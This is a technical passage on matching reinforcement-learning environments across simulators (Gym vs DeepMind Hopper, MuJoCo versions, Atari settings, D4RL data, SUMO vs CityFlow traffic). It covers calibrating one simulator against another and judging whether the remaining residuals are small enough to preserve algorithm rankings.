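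DeepMind's Hopper has one more body link and one more motorised joint than Gym's. Its reward lies between 0 and 1 at every step, whereas Gym's is the forward speed plus a bonus for staying upright, minus a small penalty for large torques. Gym also ends the episode when the robot falls, while DeepMind's version runs on to 1,000 steps and gives a fallen robot no reward. When Voelcker and colleagues switched off the early ending in Gym, SAC and ALM scored about the same, but MBPO did poorly. The early ending may therefore explain MBPO's failure in the DeepMind version, but it doesn't explain ALM's. Voelcker and colleagues did not test the extra joint and the reward separately. Their hyper-parameters also came from earlier work, mostly on the Gym version, although moderate tuning did not fix MBPO's or ALM's failure.

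The early ending mattered a great deal for DIAYN, an algorithm that receives no reward and tries to learn behaviours that are easy to tell apart. Its inventors had reported that Hopper learned a variety of dynamic movements in Gym. In the DeepMind version, Hopper moved straight into one of several fixed poses and stayed there. Poses are easy to tell apart, and without an early ending nothing discourages falling over to reach one.

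Voelcker and colleagues argue that an algorithm that can make a Hopper hop should manage it in both versions, even if they are two different robots. The ranking of algorithms changed between the versions although both used the same engine. If one version had run on PhysX, readers would probably have blamed the engine for the change.

### What to match, and in what order

The table lists what two environments must share, in the order to check it. The robot column follows the *Hopper* documentation for version 5 of the task in Gymnasium, the successor to Gym that the Farama Foundation maintains. The traffic column gives the configuration Mei and colleagues used for IDQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each signal setting.

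| Item | Robot: Hopper-v5 | Traffic: IDQN |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 11 numbers in fixed order: height, 4 angles, 6 velocities | vehicles in each lane, current signal setting |
| Actions | 3 torques between -1 and 1, held for 8 ms | next signal setting, held for 10 s |
| Reward | 1 while upright, plus forward speed, minus 0.001 × sum of squared actions | penalty for each waiting vehicle |
| End-of-episode rule | torso below 0.7 m or tilted by more than 0.2 radians | only the time limit |
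| Time limit | 1,000 actions (8 s) | 3,600 steps |
| Starting state | upright, with random shifts of up to 0.005 | empty roads |
| Scenario files | model of the robot | road network, list of vehicles |

Observations and actions need to match before the same policy can be used in both simulators. A mismatch rarely causes an error message. If two joint angles are in the wrong order, or one simulator uses degrees and the other radians, the program still runs but the policy receives wrong numbers. Gymnasium clips Hopper's velocities to between -10 and 10, so a policy trained there could receive values it never saw in training if the other simulator doesn't clip them. Any sensor noise should be the same size in both simulators.

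The researcher has to match both the action limits and how long the robot holds each action. Hopper takes four physics steps of 2 ms per action. If a second engine runs with 4 ms steps and the researcher copies the setting "four steps per action", each action lasts 16 ms. The robot then reacts half as often, and 1,000 actions take 16 seconds instead of 8.

Two reward formulas can look identical but use measurements taken at different times. In Pusher, where a robot arm pushes an object to a target, the reward depends on the distances between fingertip, object and target. Through version 4, the environment measured these distances before the physics step, while version 5 measures them after it, according to the Farama Foundation's *Pusher* changelog.

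The end-of-episode rule and the time limit need separate labels. Many algorithms estimate future reward and set that estimate to zero when an episode ends in a fall. If the environment labels the time limit as the same kind of ending, the algorithm learns to expect no further reward from a robot that is still hopping well at step 1,000.

Starting states can make a task considerably harder. Gymnasium's two-legged Walker2d starts within 0.005 radians of upright. The walker in the DeepMind suite can start at any angle, including upside down, so an algorithm must learn to stand up before it can learn to walk.

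### Why papers leave the task unclear

Castro argues that this kind of confusion comes from the field's usual practice. Papers define an algorithm on an abstract Markov decision process and then test it on software, but seldom specify how the parts of the software correspond to the theory's states, actions and rewards. He calls this the formalism-implementation gap and uses the Atari benchmark as his example.

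In common practice, the software repeats each action for four frames, merges the last two into one image, and gives the policy the four latest merged images as its state. It may remove joystick positions that have no separate effect, which leaves 8 of 18 in the game Phoenix. It starts each episode with up to 30 idle moves, and it clips every reward to the range from -1 to 1, so a reward of 1,000 counts the same as a reward of 1. Castro varied several of these choices for the algorithm DQN, with five seeds per game. Changing the number of repeated frames or stacked images greatly affected the scores. He tested only DQN, so his runs show that scores depend on these choices, but not that rankings of algorithms do.

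His remedy is to write the decision problem down in full and to name the library versions. The name of an Atari game leaves much of it open, as the settings in the Farama Foundation's *Environments* documentation make clear:

| Name of the task | Frames per action | Chance of repeating the previous action |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure-v0 | 2, 3 or 4, at random | 25% |
| Adventure-v4 | 2, 3 or 4, at random | 0 |
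| AdventureNoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | 0 |
| ALE/Adventure-v5 | 4 | 25% |

Atari games are deterministic, so a program can get a top score by memorising one sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. The random repeats are meant to prevent this, but they can also lower the score of a policy that does respond to the screen. A method tested on v5 is therefore at a disadvantage against published v4 scores, and Farama warns readers to check the setting before comparing training curves. Readers also can't tell from the environment's name whether losing a life ends the episode.

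### Same name, new version

Researchers have used Gymnasium's MuJoCo tasks in hundreds of papers, and some updates across the six versions, 0 to 5, changed the tasks themselves. In versions 2 to 4 of *Walker2D*, the robot's left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9, according to the Farama Foundation's changelog. Version 5 gives both feet 1.9, so the right foot slides less easily. A researcher rebuilding version 4 in another engine would need to copy the uneven friction to keep the task the same.

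Small corrections can also matter. Until version 5, Hopper and Walker2d received the bonus for staying upright even on steps where they had fallen. By default, an episode ends at the first such step, so the error added only one point to scores that run to thousands. Yet the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* announcement says that robots learn faster since the correction. The same release fixed a penalty for hard contacts that had always been 0.

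Sometimes a task's version stays the same while the engine underneath it changes. The four-legged robot Ant loses reward for hard contacts, and in version 3 it also observes the contact forces. Farama Foundation documentation warns that these forces are always reported as 0 with releases of mujoco-py (the package that connected Python to MuJoCo) above 2.0. An earlier bug report, *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, points out that Ant and Humanoid therefore have different rewards in MuJoCo 2.0 than in earlier releases. *Mujoco (gym)*, the documentation of EnvPool's faster re-implementation, lists 111 observations for Ant-v3 and 27 for Ant-v4. The 84 extra observations are the contact forces, so a policy in Ant-v3 may receive either informative values or zeros for them, depending on the mujoco-py release.

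Pusher-v4 does not work properly with MuJoCo 3.0.0 or later. In the discussion *Problems with Collisions in Pusher-v4*, a user who tried several releases found that collisions stopped working at 3.0.0. The object was less dense than air, and Farama raised its density in Pusher-v5.

A change of reward can reverse a ranking even when everyone reports the same metric. Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, and researchers compare algorithms on it by success rate. At some point, new reward functions replaced the old ones without any documentation. In the pick-and-place task the old reward reached about 1,200 per step, and the new one stops at 10. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, re-ran three published algorithms with both rewards, using ten seeds. These are the success rates on a set of ten tasks, in per cent:

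| Algorithm | Published | Re-run, old reward | Re-run, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

The published column comes from the paper that introduced MOORE, in which MOORE beats Soft Modularization by 17 points. But Soft Modularization's published score matches its score with the old reward, while MOORE's is much closer to its score with the new one. When both algorithms train with the same reward, MOORE's advantage disappears and Soft Modularization leads, by 10 points with the old reward and by 2 with the new. The 2-point lead means little. PaCo's published score fits neither reward's column, so something besides the reward must also differ between the studies.

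### Converting a traffic scenario

SUMO and CityFlow store road networks and vehicle lists in different formats. Mei and colleagues wrote a converter for their library and describe what else they had to do to make the two simulators comparable.

To convert a scenario from SUMO to CityFlow, Mei and colleagues first run SUMO's own routing program and export the full routes. They do this because some SUMO files give only each car's start and destination and leave the choice of roads to SUMO, while the converted file has to list every road. If the converter chose routes by some other rule, the same cars would fill different streets, and a signal policy could look bad in CityFlow because its intersection received more traffic.

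Next, they turn every junction without traffic lights into a "virtual" node in CityFlow. Otherwise CityFlow could treat it as having signals, and the learner would control lights that do not exist in SUMO. A virtual node has no signal, so it is worth checking separately whether drivers give way there as they do in SUMO.

They also use the same yellow and red durations in both simulators. Suppose a controller makes a choice every 10 seconds and each change of direction begins with yellow. A 3-second yellow leaves 7 seconds of green, while a 5-second yellow leaves 5. The simulator with the shorter yellow would have 40 per cent more green time after every change, and a policy that switches often would look much better in it.

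Finally, Mei and colleagues disable teleporting in SUMO, along with rerouting, which CityFlow lacks. With rerouting on, drivers avoid an intersection controlled by a poor policy, so average travel time partly measures their detours.

A converter from CityFlow to SUMO must sort the vehicles by departure time. Vehicles listed out of order in the SUMO file may never enter the network, and the policy would then face lighter traffic in SUMO than in CityFlow.

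Together, these changes brought the simulators' results much closer. On a Hangzhou network with 16 intersections, the average travel time under MaxPressure, a non-learning controller, was 365 seconds in CityFlow. In SUMO it was 255 seconds before the changes and 350 afterwards. Under fixed timing, the gap between the simulators shrank from 388 seconds to 154, which is still large. Some of the remaining gap may come from vehicle parameters such as acceleration, which researchers have to fit separately.

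The largest improvement that Mei and colleagues report is probably a copying error. For SOTL, another non-learning controller, travel time at a Cologne intersection in CityFlow appears to fall from 1,357 seconds to 50.58, compared with 49.98 in SUMO. The 50.58 and 49.98 figures are identical to the results for IDQN at the same intersection. In the paper's main results, SOTL takes 1,359 seconds in CityFlow and 278 in SUMO.

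### Different networks and familiar test sets

Papers on traffic signals often use different road networks, so nobody can rank their methods from the published numbers. In Mei and colleagues' survey of 21 methods, the Hangzhou network is the most common, used for seven. Six of those were tested in CityFlow with travel time reported, and the seventh in SUMO with waiting time and queue length reported. The Monaco network appears three times, always in SUMO.

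Changing the road network can reverse the ranking of two algorithms in both simulators. At a single artificial intersection, FRAP had shorter travel times than IDQN, with 104 against 117 seconds in CityFlow and 90 against 92 in SUMO, though the SUMO difference is within the variation between runs. At the Cologne intersection, IDQN had shorter travel times than FRAP, with 51 against 67 seconds in CityFlow and 50 against 93 in SUMO. A researcher who tested only the artificial intersection would recommend FRAP, and could call the result robust because both simulators gave the same ranking.

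Requiring results from both simulators can also bias the choice of networks. Mei and colleagues could not train any learning method in SUMO within an acceptable time on a Manhattan network of 7 by 28 intersections. A comparison of learning methods across the two simulators therefore leaves out the largest network, and its conclusions may not hold for big cities.

Even when everyone uses the same scenarios, methods can overfit, becoming good at the particular test and not at the problem. Researchers try many variants of an algorithm and publish the one that scores best on the familiar games or cities. Castro recommends tuning on one set of tasks and comparing algorithms only on a separate set. Early Atari researchers did this, tuning on five games, but the practice has become less common. Many papers also use a subset of the games to save computation. When Castro compared DQN with Rainbow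 on different subsets, the ranking changed greatly.

In Meta-World's multi-task sets, the robot arm trains and is tested on the same tasks, while the sets for meta-learning (learning to adapt quickly to something new) keep five tasks back for the test. A traffic benchmark can likewise keep back some of its vehicle lists. If every episode brings the same cars at the same second, a policy can adapt to that one hour of traffic. It is safer to generate several lists, keep some back before tuning starts, and convert all of them for both simulators. A test scenario must stay out of tuning in both simulators. For example, Hangzhou in SUMO is not a fair test for an algorithm tuned on Hangzhou in CityFlow.

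### Recorded data from another version

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from recorded data without acting in the environment. Researchers still usually test the resulting policy in a simulator, which may differ from the one that produced the data. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minari* that a changed time limit or a different simulator version is enough to make scores incomparable, and that the mismatch can't be detected from the recorded numbers.

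Their main example is D4RL, a 2020 collection that is still the standard benchmark in offline learning. Its data comes from versions of Gym and mujoco-py that nobody maintains any more, and the settings were not stored with it. In 2020 the Walker2d robot's feet still had unequal friction, so D4RL's Walker2d recordings almost certainly come from a robot with a slippery right foot. Anyone who trains a policy on them and tests it in Walker2d-v5 is testing it on a different robot.

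Younis and colleagues regenerated many of D4RL's data sets with current software. The new data differ from the old because the simulators and tasks have changed. AntMaze, in which the Ant robot walks through a maze, is one task that changed. In one variant, episodes continue after the robot reaches the goal. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for its robotics tasks, this variant used to move the goal before computing the reward, and version 4 corrected the order.

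Scores can differ even if the policies perform equally well. Offline papers usually report a normalised score,

$$100 \times \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where $R$ is the policy's return, $R_{\min}$ that of a random policy and $R_{\max}$ that of an expert. In a separate set of MuJoCo data that Younis and colleagues recorded, the Walker2d expert earns 1.49 times the return of D4RL's expert. A policy that matches the old expert would score 100 on D4RL's scale and only about 67 on the new one, if the random policy's return is close to zero.

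Confusion also arises within D4RL, whose MuJoCo data exist in versions 0, 1 and 2. *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the paper introducing Decision Transformer, a well-known offline method, compared its version 2 results with version 0 scores for the rival method CQL. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) attributes some of the conflicting results between papers to such mixing, and adds that many papers do not clearly state which version they used. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) still uses version 0 for AntMaze, alongside version 2 for the MuJoCo tasks. This is legitimate as long as every method in the comparison learns from the same versions.

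To prevent such mismatches, the Minari library can store a description of the environment with the data, including any code that modified the environment, the seeds of the episodes and the required software versions. A researcher can then rebuild the environment with one command and test the policy there, and the library checks whether the installed software matches. The library does not require the software versions, so the person who records the data has to remember to list them.

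## Calibrating one simulator against another

Once two environments share a task, the remaining differences come mostly from the simulators' rules, such as how quickly cars pull away from a light or how much force a contact produces. Calibration adjusts the parameters of one simulator (B) until it behaves like the other (A). Adjusting B can't remove every difference. CityFlow, for example, has no equivalent of the random braking of SUMO's drivers, although a researcher can switch that off in SUMO. A calibration therefore produces a set of parameters and a residual, which is the mismatch that remains, and the size of the residual determines which comparisons the two simulators can support.

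### Halving the time step

Before comparing two simulators, a researcher should check how much each one's results change with its time step, by running the same policies at the usual step and at half of it. With many update formulas, the error is proportional to the step. Halving the step then removes half the error, so the change in the result is about as large as the error that remains.

The car in the earlier example accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² for five seconds and should travel 25 m. Halving SUMO's one-second step cuts the distance from 30 m to 27.5 m, and this 2.5 m change is a correct estimate of the remaining error. CityFlow's update gives 25 m with either step. A researcher who skipped this test might make SUMO's drivers accelerate more slowly to remove extra distance that comes from the arithmetic.

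The time between decisions has to stay the same, so a signal controller that decides every 10 seconds needs 20 half-second steps per decision. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) tested six variants of MaxPressure in SUMO with decision intervals from 6 to 24 seconds. The interval had a large effect on the average delay, and the best interval differed between variants.

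By default, drivers in SUMO choose a new speed once per simulation step, so halving the step makes them react more often as well as making the arithmetic more accurate. Changing the step also changes the random numbers used to simulate random braking, so a small change in the score may be noise. The researcher therefore needs to run several seeds at each step size.

Some simulation errors grow as the time step shrinks. PhysX separates overlapping bodies within one step, so halving the step roughly doubles the speed at which they fly apart, unless the simulator caps that speed. If a grasping policy's score falls each time the step is halved, the likely cause is a contact artifact, and adjusting friction or mass will not remove it.

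### Replaying actions and running reference controllers

The next test keeps the policy from reacting to B. The researcher records the actions the policy chose in A, starts B from the same state, applies the same actions at the same times, and compares the two trajectories. For a robot, the researcher compares joint angles and object positions. For traffic, the actions are the sequence of green phases, and the researcher compares the number of cars that cross during each green and the queue in each lane.

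Small differences can grow quickly, as with the balanced pole, so the trajectories may separate over a long replay even if the engines are nearly identical. It is better to cut the recording into short segments and reset B to A's recorded state at the start of each. This is easy in a physics engine, which accepts positions and velocities directly. It is harder in a traffic simulator, where the researcher would have to place hundreds of moving cars, so a replay there may have to start from empty roads.

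*Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of test to a simulator of a large retailer's stock. It compares the simulator with real records instead of a second simulator, but the method is the same. Given the real orders, deliveries and sales, the simulator's stock equations reproduced the real stock levels with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. The equations were therefore accurate, and the larger errors elsewhere came from the parts of the simulator that predict orders and deliveries.

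They also compared restarting the simulator from the real state every week with letting it run on. Without restarts, $R^2$ for weekly deliveries of each product fell from 0.47 to 0.12, while the overall ratio of real to simulated deliveries hardly changed. Short segments are therefore better for finding a wrong rule, and long runs are useful for checking whether totals still agree.

A replay can also help find errors in the observations. If replayed actions lead to matching trajectories but the policy behaves differently in B, the policy is probably receiving different observations there. If the replayed trajectories diverge but the policy behaves similarly in both simulators, the policy is probably correcting for the differences as it runs.

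The next step is to run reference controllers in both simulators. Mei and colleagues used MaxPressure, fixed timing and SOTL because all three are deterministic once the road network and the vehicle list are fixed. The controllers also help with diagnosis because they use different information. Fixed timing observes nothing, so a wrong queue count cannot affect it. If fixed timing gives the same travel time in both simulators and MaxPressure doesn't, the queue counts are the first thing to check. If fixed timing gives different travel times, the cause is more likely in the drivers' behaviour or the converted traffic. For a robot arm, scripted motions such as holding a pose or closing the gripper with a set force can serve as reference controllers.

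### The fitting problem

Suppose these tests leave differences that the parameters could plausibly explain. The researcher chooses $K$ summary statistics, such as mean travel time or the number of cars that cross per green, and measures them in A. Let $S_k^A$ be the value of the $k$-th statistic in A, and $S_k^B(\theta)$ its value in B with parameters $\theta$. Fitting means finding

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{S_k^B(\theta)-S_k^A}{\sigma_k}\right)^2.$$

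Here $\sigma_k$ is how much the statistic varies from run to run, which puts seconds and cars on one scale. A travel time that is off by 6 seconds and varies by 3 seconds adds 4 to the sum, as does a queue that is off by one car and varies by half a car. The sum should include only statistics that the controller or the fitted parameters can influence. For Wang and colleagues' simulator, real sales were almost equal to simulated sales on average, mainly because the simulator replays real demand. A fit to sales alone would therefore have looked almost perfect, even though real orders were only about 70 per cent of simulated orders.

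The statistics can also be the full trajectories, compared point by point under identical actions. *A User's Guide to Calibrating Robotics Simulators* (Mehta, Handa and colleagues, 2020) measures the distance this way in SIPE, a benchmark for parameter-fitting methods. This uses more of the data than a few averages do, but works badly when trajectories diverge for reasons unrelated to the parameters.

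### Four ways to find the parameters

The oldest method is manual adjustment. *Exploring DMD-type Algorithms for Modeling Signalised Intersections* (2021) adjusted four SUMO parameters until the simulated traffic volumes matched counts from a real intersection, with a correlation of 0.96. It then checked the average speed at the road detectors, which it had not fitted, and every simulated value was within 5 miles per hour of the real one. Manual adjustment works for a handful of parameters, but it is hard to repeat exactly, and the person doing it can stop when the result looks right.

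To calibrate B by regression, the researcher runs B many times with randomly chosen parameters, trains a model to predict the parameters from the resulting trajectory, and then applies the model to a trajectory from A. The model always outputs parameter values, even if B cannot reproduce A's behavior with any parameters.

Bayesian optimisation suits simulators that are slow to run. It keeps a statistical estimate of how the distance depends on the parameters, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. For the next run, it picks a parameter set that looks promising or is in a poorly explored region.

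Simulation-based inference also starts from many runs of B with random parameters, but it trains a neural network to output a probability distribution over parameters. Given A's statistics, the network returns a range of plausible values instead of a single best one.

Mehta and colleagues compared these automatic methods, and three others, on nine simulated robot tasks with between 2 and 51 unknown parameters. Plain regression generally did well, and Bayesian optimisation did well on the tasks with many parameters, though the accuracy varied a lot between parameters. Two methods that track several candidate parameter sets did well on average, but their individual candidates varied widely. The team also trained new policies in the fitted simulator and ran them in the target. Policies trained on a range of parameter sets usually did better than those trained on one best estimate.

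SIPE's main limitation is that its target trajectories came from the same simulator with its default parameters, so a perfect match was always possible. When B is MuJoCo and A is PhysX, no parameter set gives a perfect match, and a method that recovers known parameters well may still do badly. The results also average only three trials per experiment, and the team tuned the methods on two of the nine tasks.

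Al Rafi and colleagues used simulation-based inference to calibrate one traffic simulator, CityFlow, against another, SUMO. They changed SUMO's drivers to imitate rain, snow, and light and heavy vehicle loads, then fitted five CityFlow parameters: headway, minimum gap, acceleration, braking and vehicle length. The method used one SUMO run in each of 100 training episodes. Policies trained this way recovered about as much performance in SUMO as policies trained on widely varied random parameters with no SUMO runs. One possible reason is that the altered SUMO drivers also hesitate for up to three quarters of a second before pulling away, which none of the five CityFlow parameters describes. Random variation can prepare a policy for SUMO, but it doesn't estimate the policy's score there, so a comparison still needs a calibrated simulator.

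Fitting parameters can also hide an error in the scenario. *Automatic Calibration of Mesoscopic Traffic Simulation Using Vehicle Trajectory Data* (2025) fitted a model of traffic in Birmingham to recorded trips. Two simpler versions of the model had larger errors in travel time, mainly because the simulated drivers took unreasonable routes. Adjusting only speeds and accelerations could have compensated for the bad routes with unrealistic driving.

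A last option is to correct B's output without changing its parameters. After the first four weeks of a deployment, Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line from forecasts to real outcomes and used it to correct later forecasts. In the best case, the average error fell from 9.4 to 6.9 per cent, but the gains were uneven and mostly at horizons of three weeks or less. Such a correction has little value for comparing methods, because applying the same upward-sloping line to every method's score leaves their ranking unchanged.

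### Why different parameters fit equally well

Take cars that follow each other through a green light at a steady speed $v$. Each driver keeps a time headway $\tau$ plus a minimum gap $g$, and each car has length $\ell$. The time between two cars passing the stop line is

$$\tau + \frac{\ell+g}{v}.$$

SUMO's default car is 5 m long, with a minimum gap of 2.5 m and a headway of 1 second. At 13.4 m/s, one passes every 1.56 seconds. Cars that are 4.3 m long, with a gap of 0.5 m and a headway of 1.2 seconds, also pass every 1.56 seconds at that speed. Both parameter sets give a flow of about 2,300 cars an hour, so we could not tell them apart by fitting to traffic volumes.

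The two parameter sets differ once traffic stops. A queue of ten default cars takes up 75 m, while ten of the shorter cars take up 48 m. On a 60 m block, only the queue of default cars reaches back into the previous intersection. A controller that keeps queues short would get the same score with either set, but one that lets them build up would not.

Robots have the same problem. If an arm pushes a block slowly across a table, the force it needs is the friction coefficient times the block's weight, so a 200-gram block with a coefficient of 0.5 resists as much as a 100-gram block with a coefficient of 1. It takes a different motion, such as lifting the block, to tell the two apart. Mehta and colleagues think this ambiguity probably explains why SimOpt, one of the methods they tested, did poorly on tasks with few parameters.

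The best remedy is to measure or copy whatever parameters the researcher can, such as car length or a block's mass, and to fit only the rest. It also helps to add statistics that respond differently to each parameter, such as the queue length in metres in the traffic example. Simulation-based inference has an advantage when the data don't determine the parameters, because it can return a wide distribution, whereas the other methods return one arbitrary answer.

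A good match on the fitted data therefore proves little, and the researcher needs to test on data left out of the fit. SIPE includes separate trajectories for fitting, tuning and testing, and test environments whose parameters lie outside the fitted range. In a traffic study, the researcher could fit the parameters on one vehicle list with MaxPressure and fixed timing, then test them unchanged on a busier list with SOTL.

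### LibSignal before and after calibration

Mei and colleagues published the calibration of their library, LibSignal, in a 2022 preprint and again in a 2024 journal article, and the numbers differ. The table gives average travel times on a four-by-four grid in seconds, with CityFlow first and SUMO second:

| Controller | 2022, before | 2022, after | 2024, before | 2024, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
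| MaxPressure | 161 / 144 | 143 / 144 | 161 / 154 | 161 / 154 |
| Fixed timing | 291 / 195 | 180 / 195 | 291 / 222 | 259 / 222 |
| SOTL | 186 / 208 | 188 / 208 | 186 / 231 | 196 / 231 |

In the 2022 figures, the calibration looks successful. The gap between the simulators under fixed timing shrinks from 96 seconds to 15. Before calibration, fixed timing was the slowest controller in CityFlow and SOTL was the slowest in SUMO. Afterwards, the controllers rank in the same order in both. The gap under SOTL falls only from 23 seconds to 21.

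The 2024 figures are less encouraging. The two simulators still differ by 37 seconds under fixed timing and rank the methods differently. SOTL beats fixed timing by 63 seconds in CityFlow but loses to it by 9 seconds in SUMO. SUMO's figure for fixed timing also rose from 195 to 222 seconds between the two publications, so something in the software or settings probably changed.

The journal article also corrects the results for the Cologne intersection, where the preprint gave SOTL the same travel times as IDQN, apparently through a copying error. After calibration, SOTL's travel time is 1,187 seconds in CityFlow and 1,219 in SUMO, matching Mei and colleagues' main results for that year, while IDQN's is 58 and 62. SOTL jams the intersection in both simulators, and its travel times agree within 3 per cent. But 618 vehicles finished their trips in CityFlow and only 421 in SUMO, so a calibration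 judged by travel time alone would miss that about a third fewer vehicles finished in SUMO.

The article's figure of 66 seconds for SOTL in SUMO before calibration is still odd, because SUMO's figures for the other two controllers are the same before and after. Disabling teleporting could explain this, since teleporting matters only when cars are stuck, but the 66 could also be another mistake in the table.

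Most of the steps that Mei and colleagues call calibration are the scenario conversions described in the previous section. The journal version adds a vehicle type that limits the maximum speed, and it changes the rule for switching between signal phases. The listed steps don't include a search over driver parameters, so fitting those parameters might reduce the remaining gap.

As a final check, the team trained IDQN separately in each simulator at Cologne and took the similar travel times, 58 and 62 seconds, as proof that the calibration was correct. Similar times after separate training are weak evidence. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* ranks several criteria for the similarity of two simulators by strength, and the weakest is that the best achievable scores match. Two simulators can meet this criterion and still give different scores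 for every other policy. At Cologne, travel times under MPLight, another learned method, were 60 seconds in CityFlow and 85 in SUMO.

### How small the residual has to be

The travel times that Al Rafi and colleagues measured after calibration show how much a residual can matter. The researchers moved two controllers, DQN and PressLight, from CityFlow to SUMO. PressLight learns to reduce the queue differences that MaxPressure uses. In the table, all figures are in seconds, the residual is the SUMO time minus the CityFlow time, and a positive lead means DQN was faster.

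| Network (signals) | DQN residual | PressLight residual | DQN's lead in CityFlow | DQN's lead in SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe (1) | 8.2 | 16.3 | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| Bullhead City (1) | 9.4 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Cologne (1) | 13.3 | 12.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Ingolstadt (1) | 5.8 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Hangzhou (1) | 0.3 | 8.3 | −1.6 | 6.4 |
| Tempe (16) | 5.8 | 15.5 | 0.1 | 9.8 |
| Bullhead City (3) | 19.3 | 18.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
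| Cologne (3) | 3.6 | 7.3 | −3.5 | 0.2 |
| Ingolstadt (7) | 19.1 | 15.4 | 0.2 | −3.5 |
| Hangzhou (16) | 3.8 | 17.7 | −5.9 | 8.0 |

The median residual is about 9 seconds, and the largest in relative terms is 32 per cent, for DQN at the single Cologne intersection. Every residual is positive, so a better fit might have removed part of the shift. Al Rafi and colleagues ran fixed timing and MaxPressure directly in SUMO as references, so we can't tell from those runs whether these controllers are also slower in SUMO than in CityFlow.

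The ranking of DQN and PressLight reverses between the simulators on four of the ten networks: both Hangzhou networks, the larger Cologne network and the larger Ingolstadt one. The gaps between the two methods in CityFlow are at most 5.9 seconds, and most are under 3, so a typical residual is several times as large as the gap.

Two of the swaps are too small to mean much. DQN leads by only 0.2 seconds in SUMO on the larger Cologne network and in CityFlow on the larger Ingolstadt network. In Mei and colleagues' CityFlow experiments, travel times for IDQN and PressLight at the Cologne intersection had a standard deviation of about 2 seconds between runs. Al Rafi and colleagues trained with a single seed, and CityFlow's results vary slightly even with a fixed seed because it runs on several threads. As noted earlier, the way they chose their saved policies probably also makes the residuals look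 a little too small.

A residual must therefore be small compared with the difference between methods that the researcher wants to detect. If method 1 has residual $r_1$ and method 2 has $r_2$, moving from A to B changes the gap between the methods by $r_2 - r_1$, so a residual that both methods share cancels out. On the larger Bullhead City network, both policies are about 19 seconds slower in SUMO, yet DQN's lead stays between 2 and 3 seconds. On the larger Hangzhou network, the residuals are 3.8 and 17.7 seconds, and the ranking reverses.

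The residuals in the table range from 0.3 to 19.3 seconds. A lead of more than 19 seconds in CityFlow would therefore hold under any combination of them, but a lead of 3 seconds might not. A new method's residual is unknown until someone measures it. The best available guide is the spread among methods already tested, but the new residual may fall outside it.

The same calibration is good enough for Al Rafi and colleagues' purpose, which was to measure how much performance policies lose when they face faulty sensors or delayed signals. Some of those losses reach hundreds or thousands of seconds, and a residual of 9 seconds hardly affects them.

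### Fidelity depends on the policy

The Hangzhou figures suggest that a calibration can be accurate for one policy and poor for another. Mei and colleagues' journal results show this more clearly, because they include two controllers that differ only in phase length. At the Cologne intersection, fixed timing with 30-second phases gives a travel time of 167 seconds in CityFlow and 176 in SUMO. With 10-second phases, the times are 175 and 240, so the gap between the simulators grows from 9 seconds to 65. Neither controller learns or observes anything, so training noise plays no part. Shorter phases make vehicles start from rest more often, which is when the two simulators' driving rules differ most. They also spend more of each hour on yellow lights, which brings the intersection closer to capacity, where a small loss of flow produces long queues.

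In the 2022 preprint, SUMO's travel times were 51 seconds longer than CityFlow's with the short phases and 48 seconds shorter with the long ones. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of seconds, or multiplying SUMO's travel times by a single factor, could not have removed both gaps.

Wang and colleagues tested the same idea in their inventory simulator. In a year-long randomised trial on about 20,000 products, they used a new learned ordering policy for some products and the old policy for the rest. They then simulated the new policy for every product. The simulated results matched the real ones better for products that had used the new policy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, as the team partly acknowledges, because for the other products they compared a simulation of the new policy with real results from the old one. Those results would differ even if the simulator were perfect.

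Researchers should fit a calibration with one set of policies and test it with the policies they want to compare. Each method's final policy should run in both simulators with the fitted parameters frozen, and the paper should list one residual per method instead of an average. An average can hide an important error, because a model may predict 99 per cent of transitions correctly and fail on one that a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* recommends reporting the largest difference in score over a set of policies that were not used in the fitting.

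Training makes this more likely, because a reinforcement-learning algorithm searches for whatever raises its score, including behavior that exploits mistakes in the simulator. If a researcher calibrates CityFlow with MaxPressure and then trains a new policy in it, the policy may create traffic conditions that MaxPressure never produced. The researcher therefore has to repeat the calibration test with the new policy.

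## Choosing and computing the performance metric

A residual also includes any difference in how the two simulators compute the score. This may explain why SOTL's travel time at the Cologne intersection was 1,359 seconds in CityFlow but 278 in SUMO in Mei and colleagues' 2022 results. Almost the same number of vehicles got through (515 and 511), and the queues were about equally long (105 and 98 vehicles), so the simulators most likely handle cars stuck in the jam differently when they compute travel time.

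### Five traffic metrics

The table puts the definitions in LibSignal's *Metrics* documentation into symbols. Vehicle $i$ of $N$ enters the network at time $a_i$, leaves at $b_i$ and has a route of $L_i$ metres. The speed limit is $v_{\max}$, the simulation lasts $T$ seconds, and $q(t)$ vehicles are waiting at second $t$.

| Metric | Formula | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Average travel time | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (b_i-a_i)$ | seconds |
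| Queue length | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t q(t)$ | vehicles |
| Approximate delay (one lane, $n$ vehicles with speeds $v_i$) | $1-\frac{\sum_i v_i}{n\,v_{\max}}$ | none; from 0 to 1 |
| Real delay | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (b_i-a_i-L_i/v_{\max})$ | seconds |
| Throughput | number of vehicles with $b_i \le T$ | vehicles |

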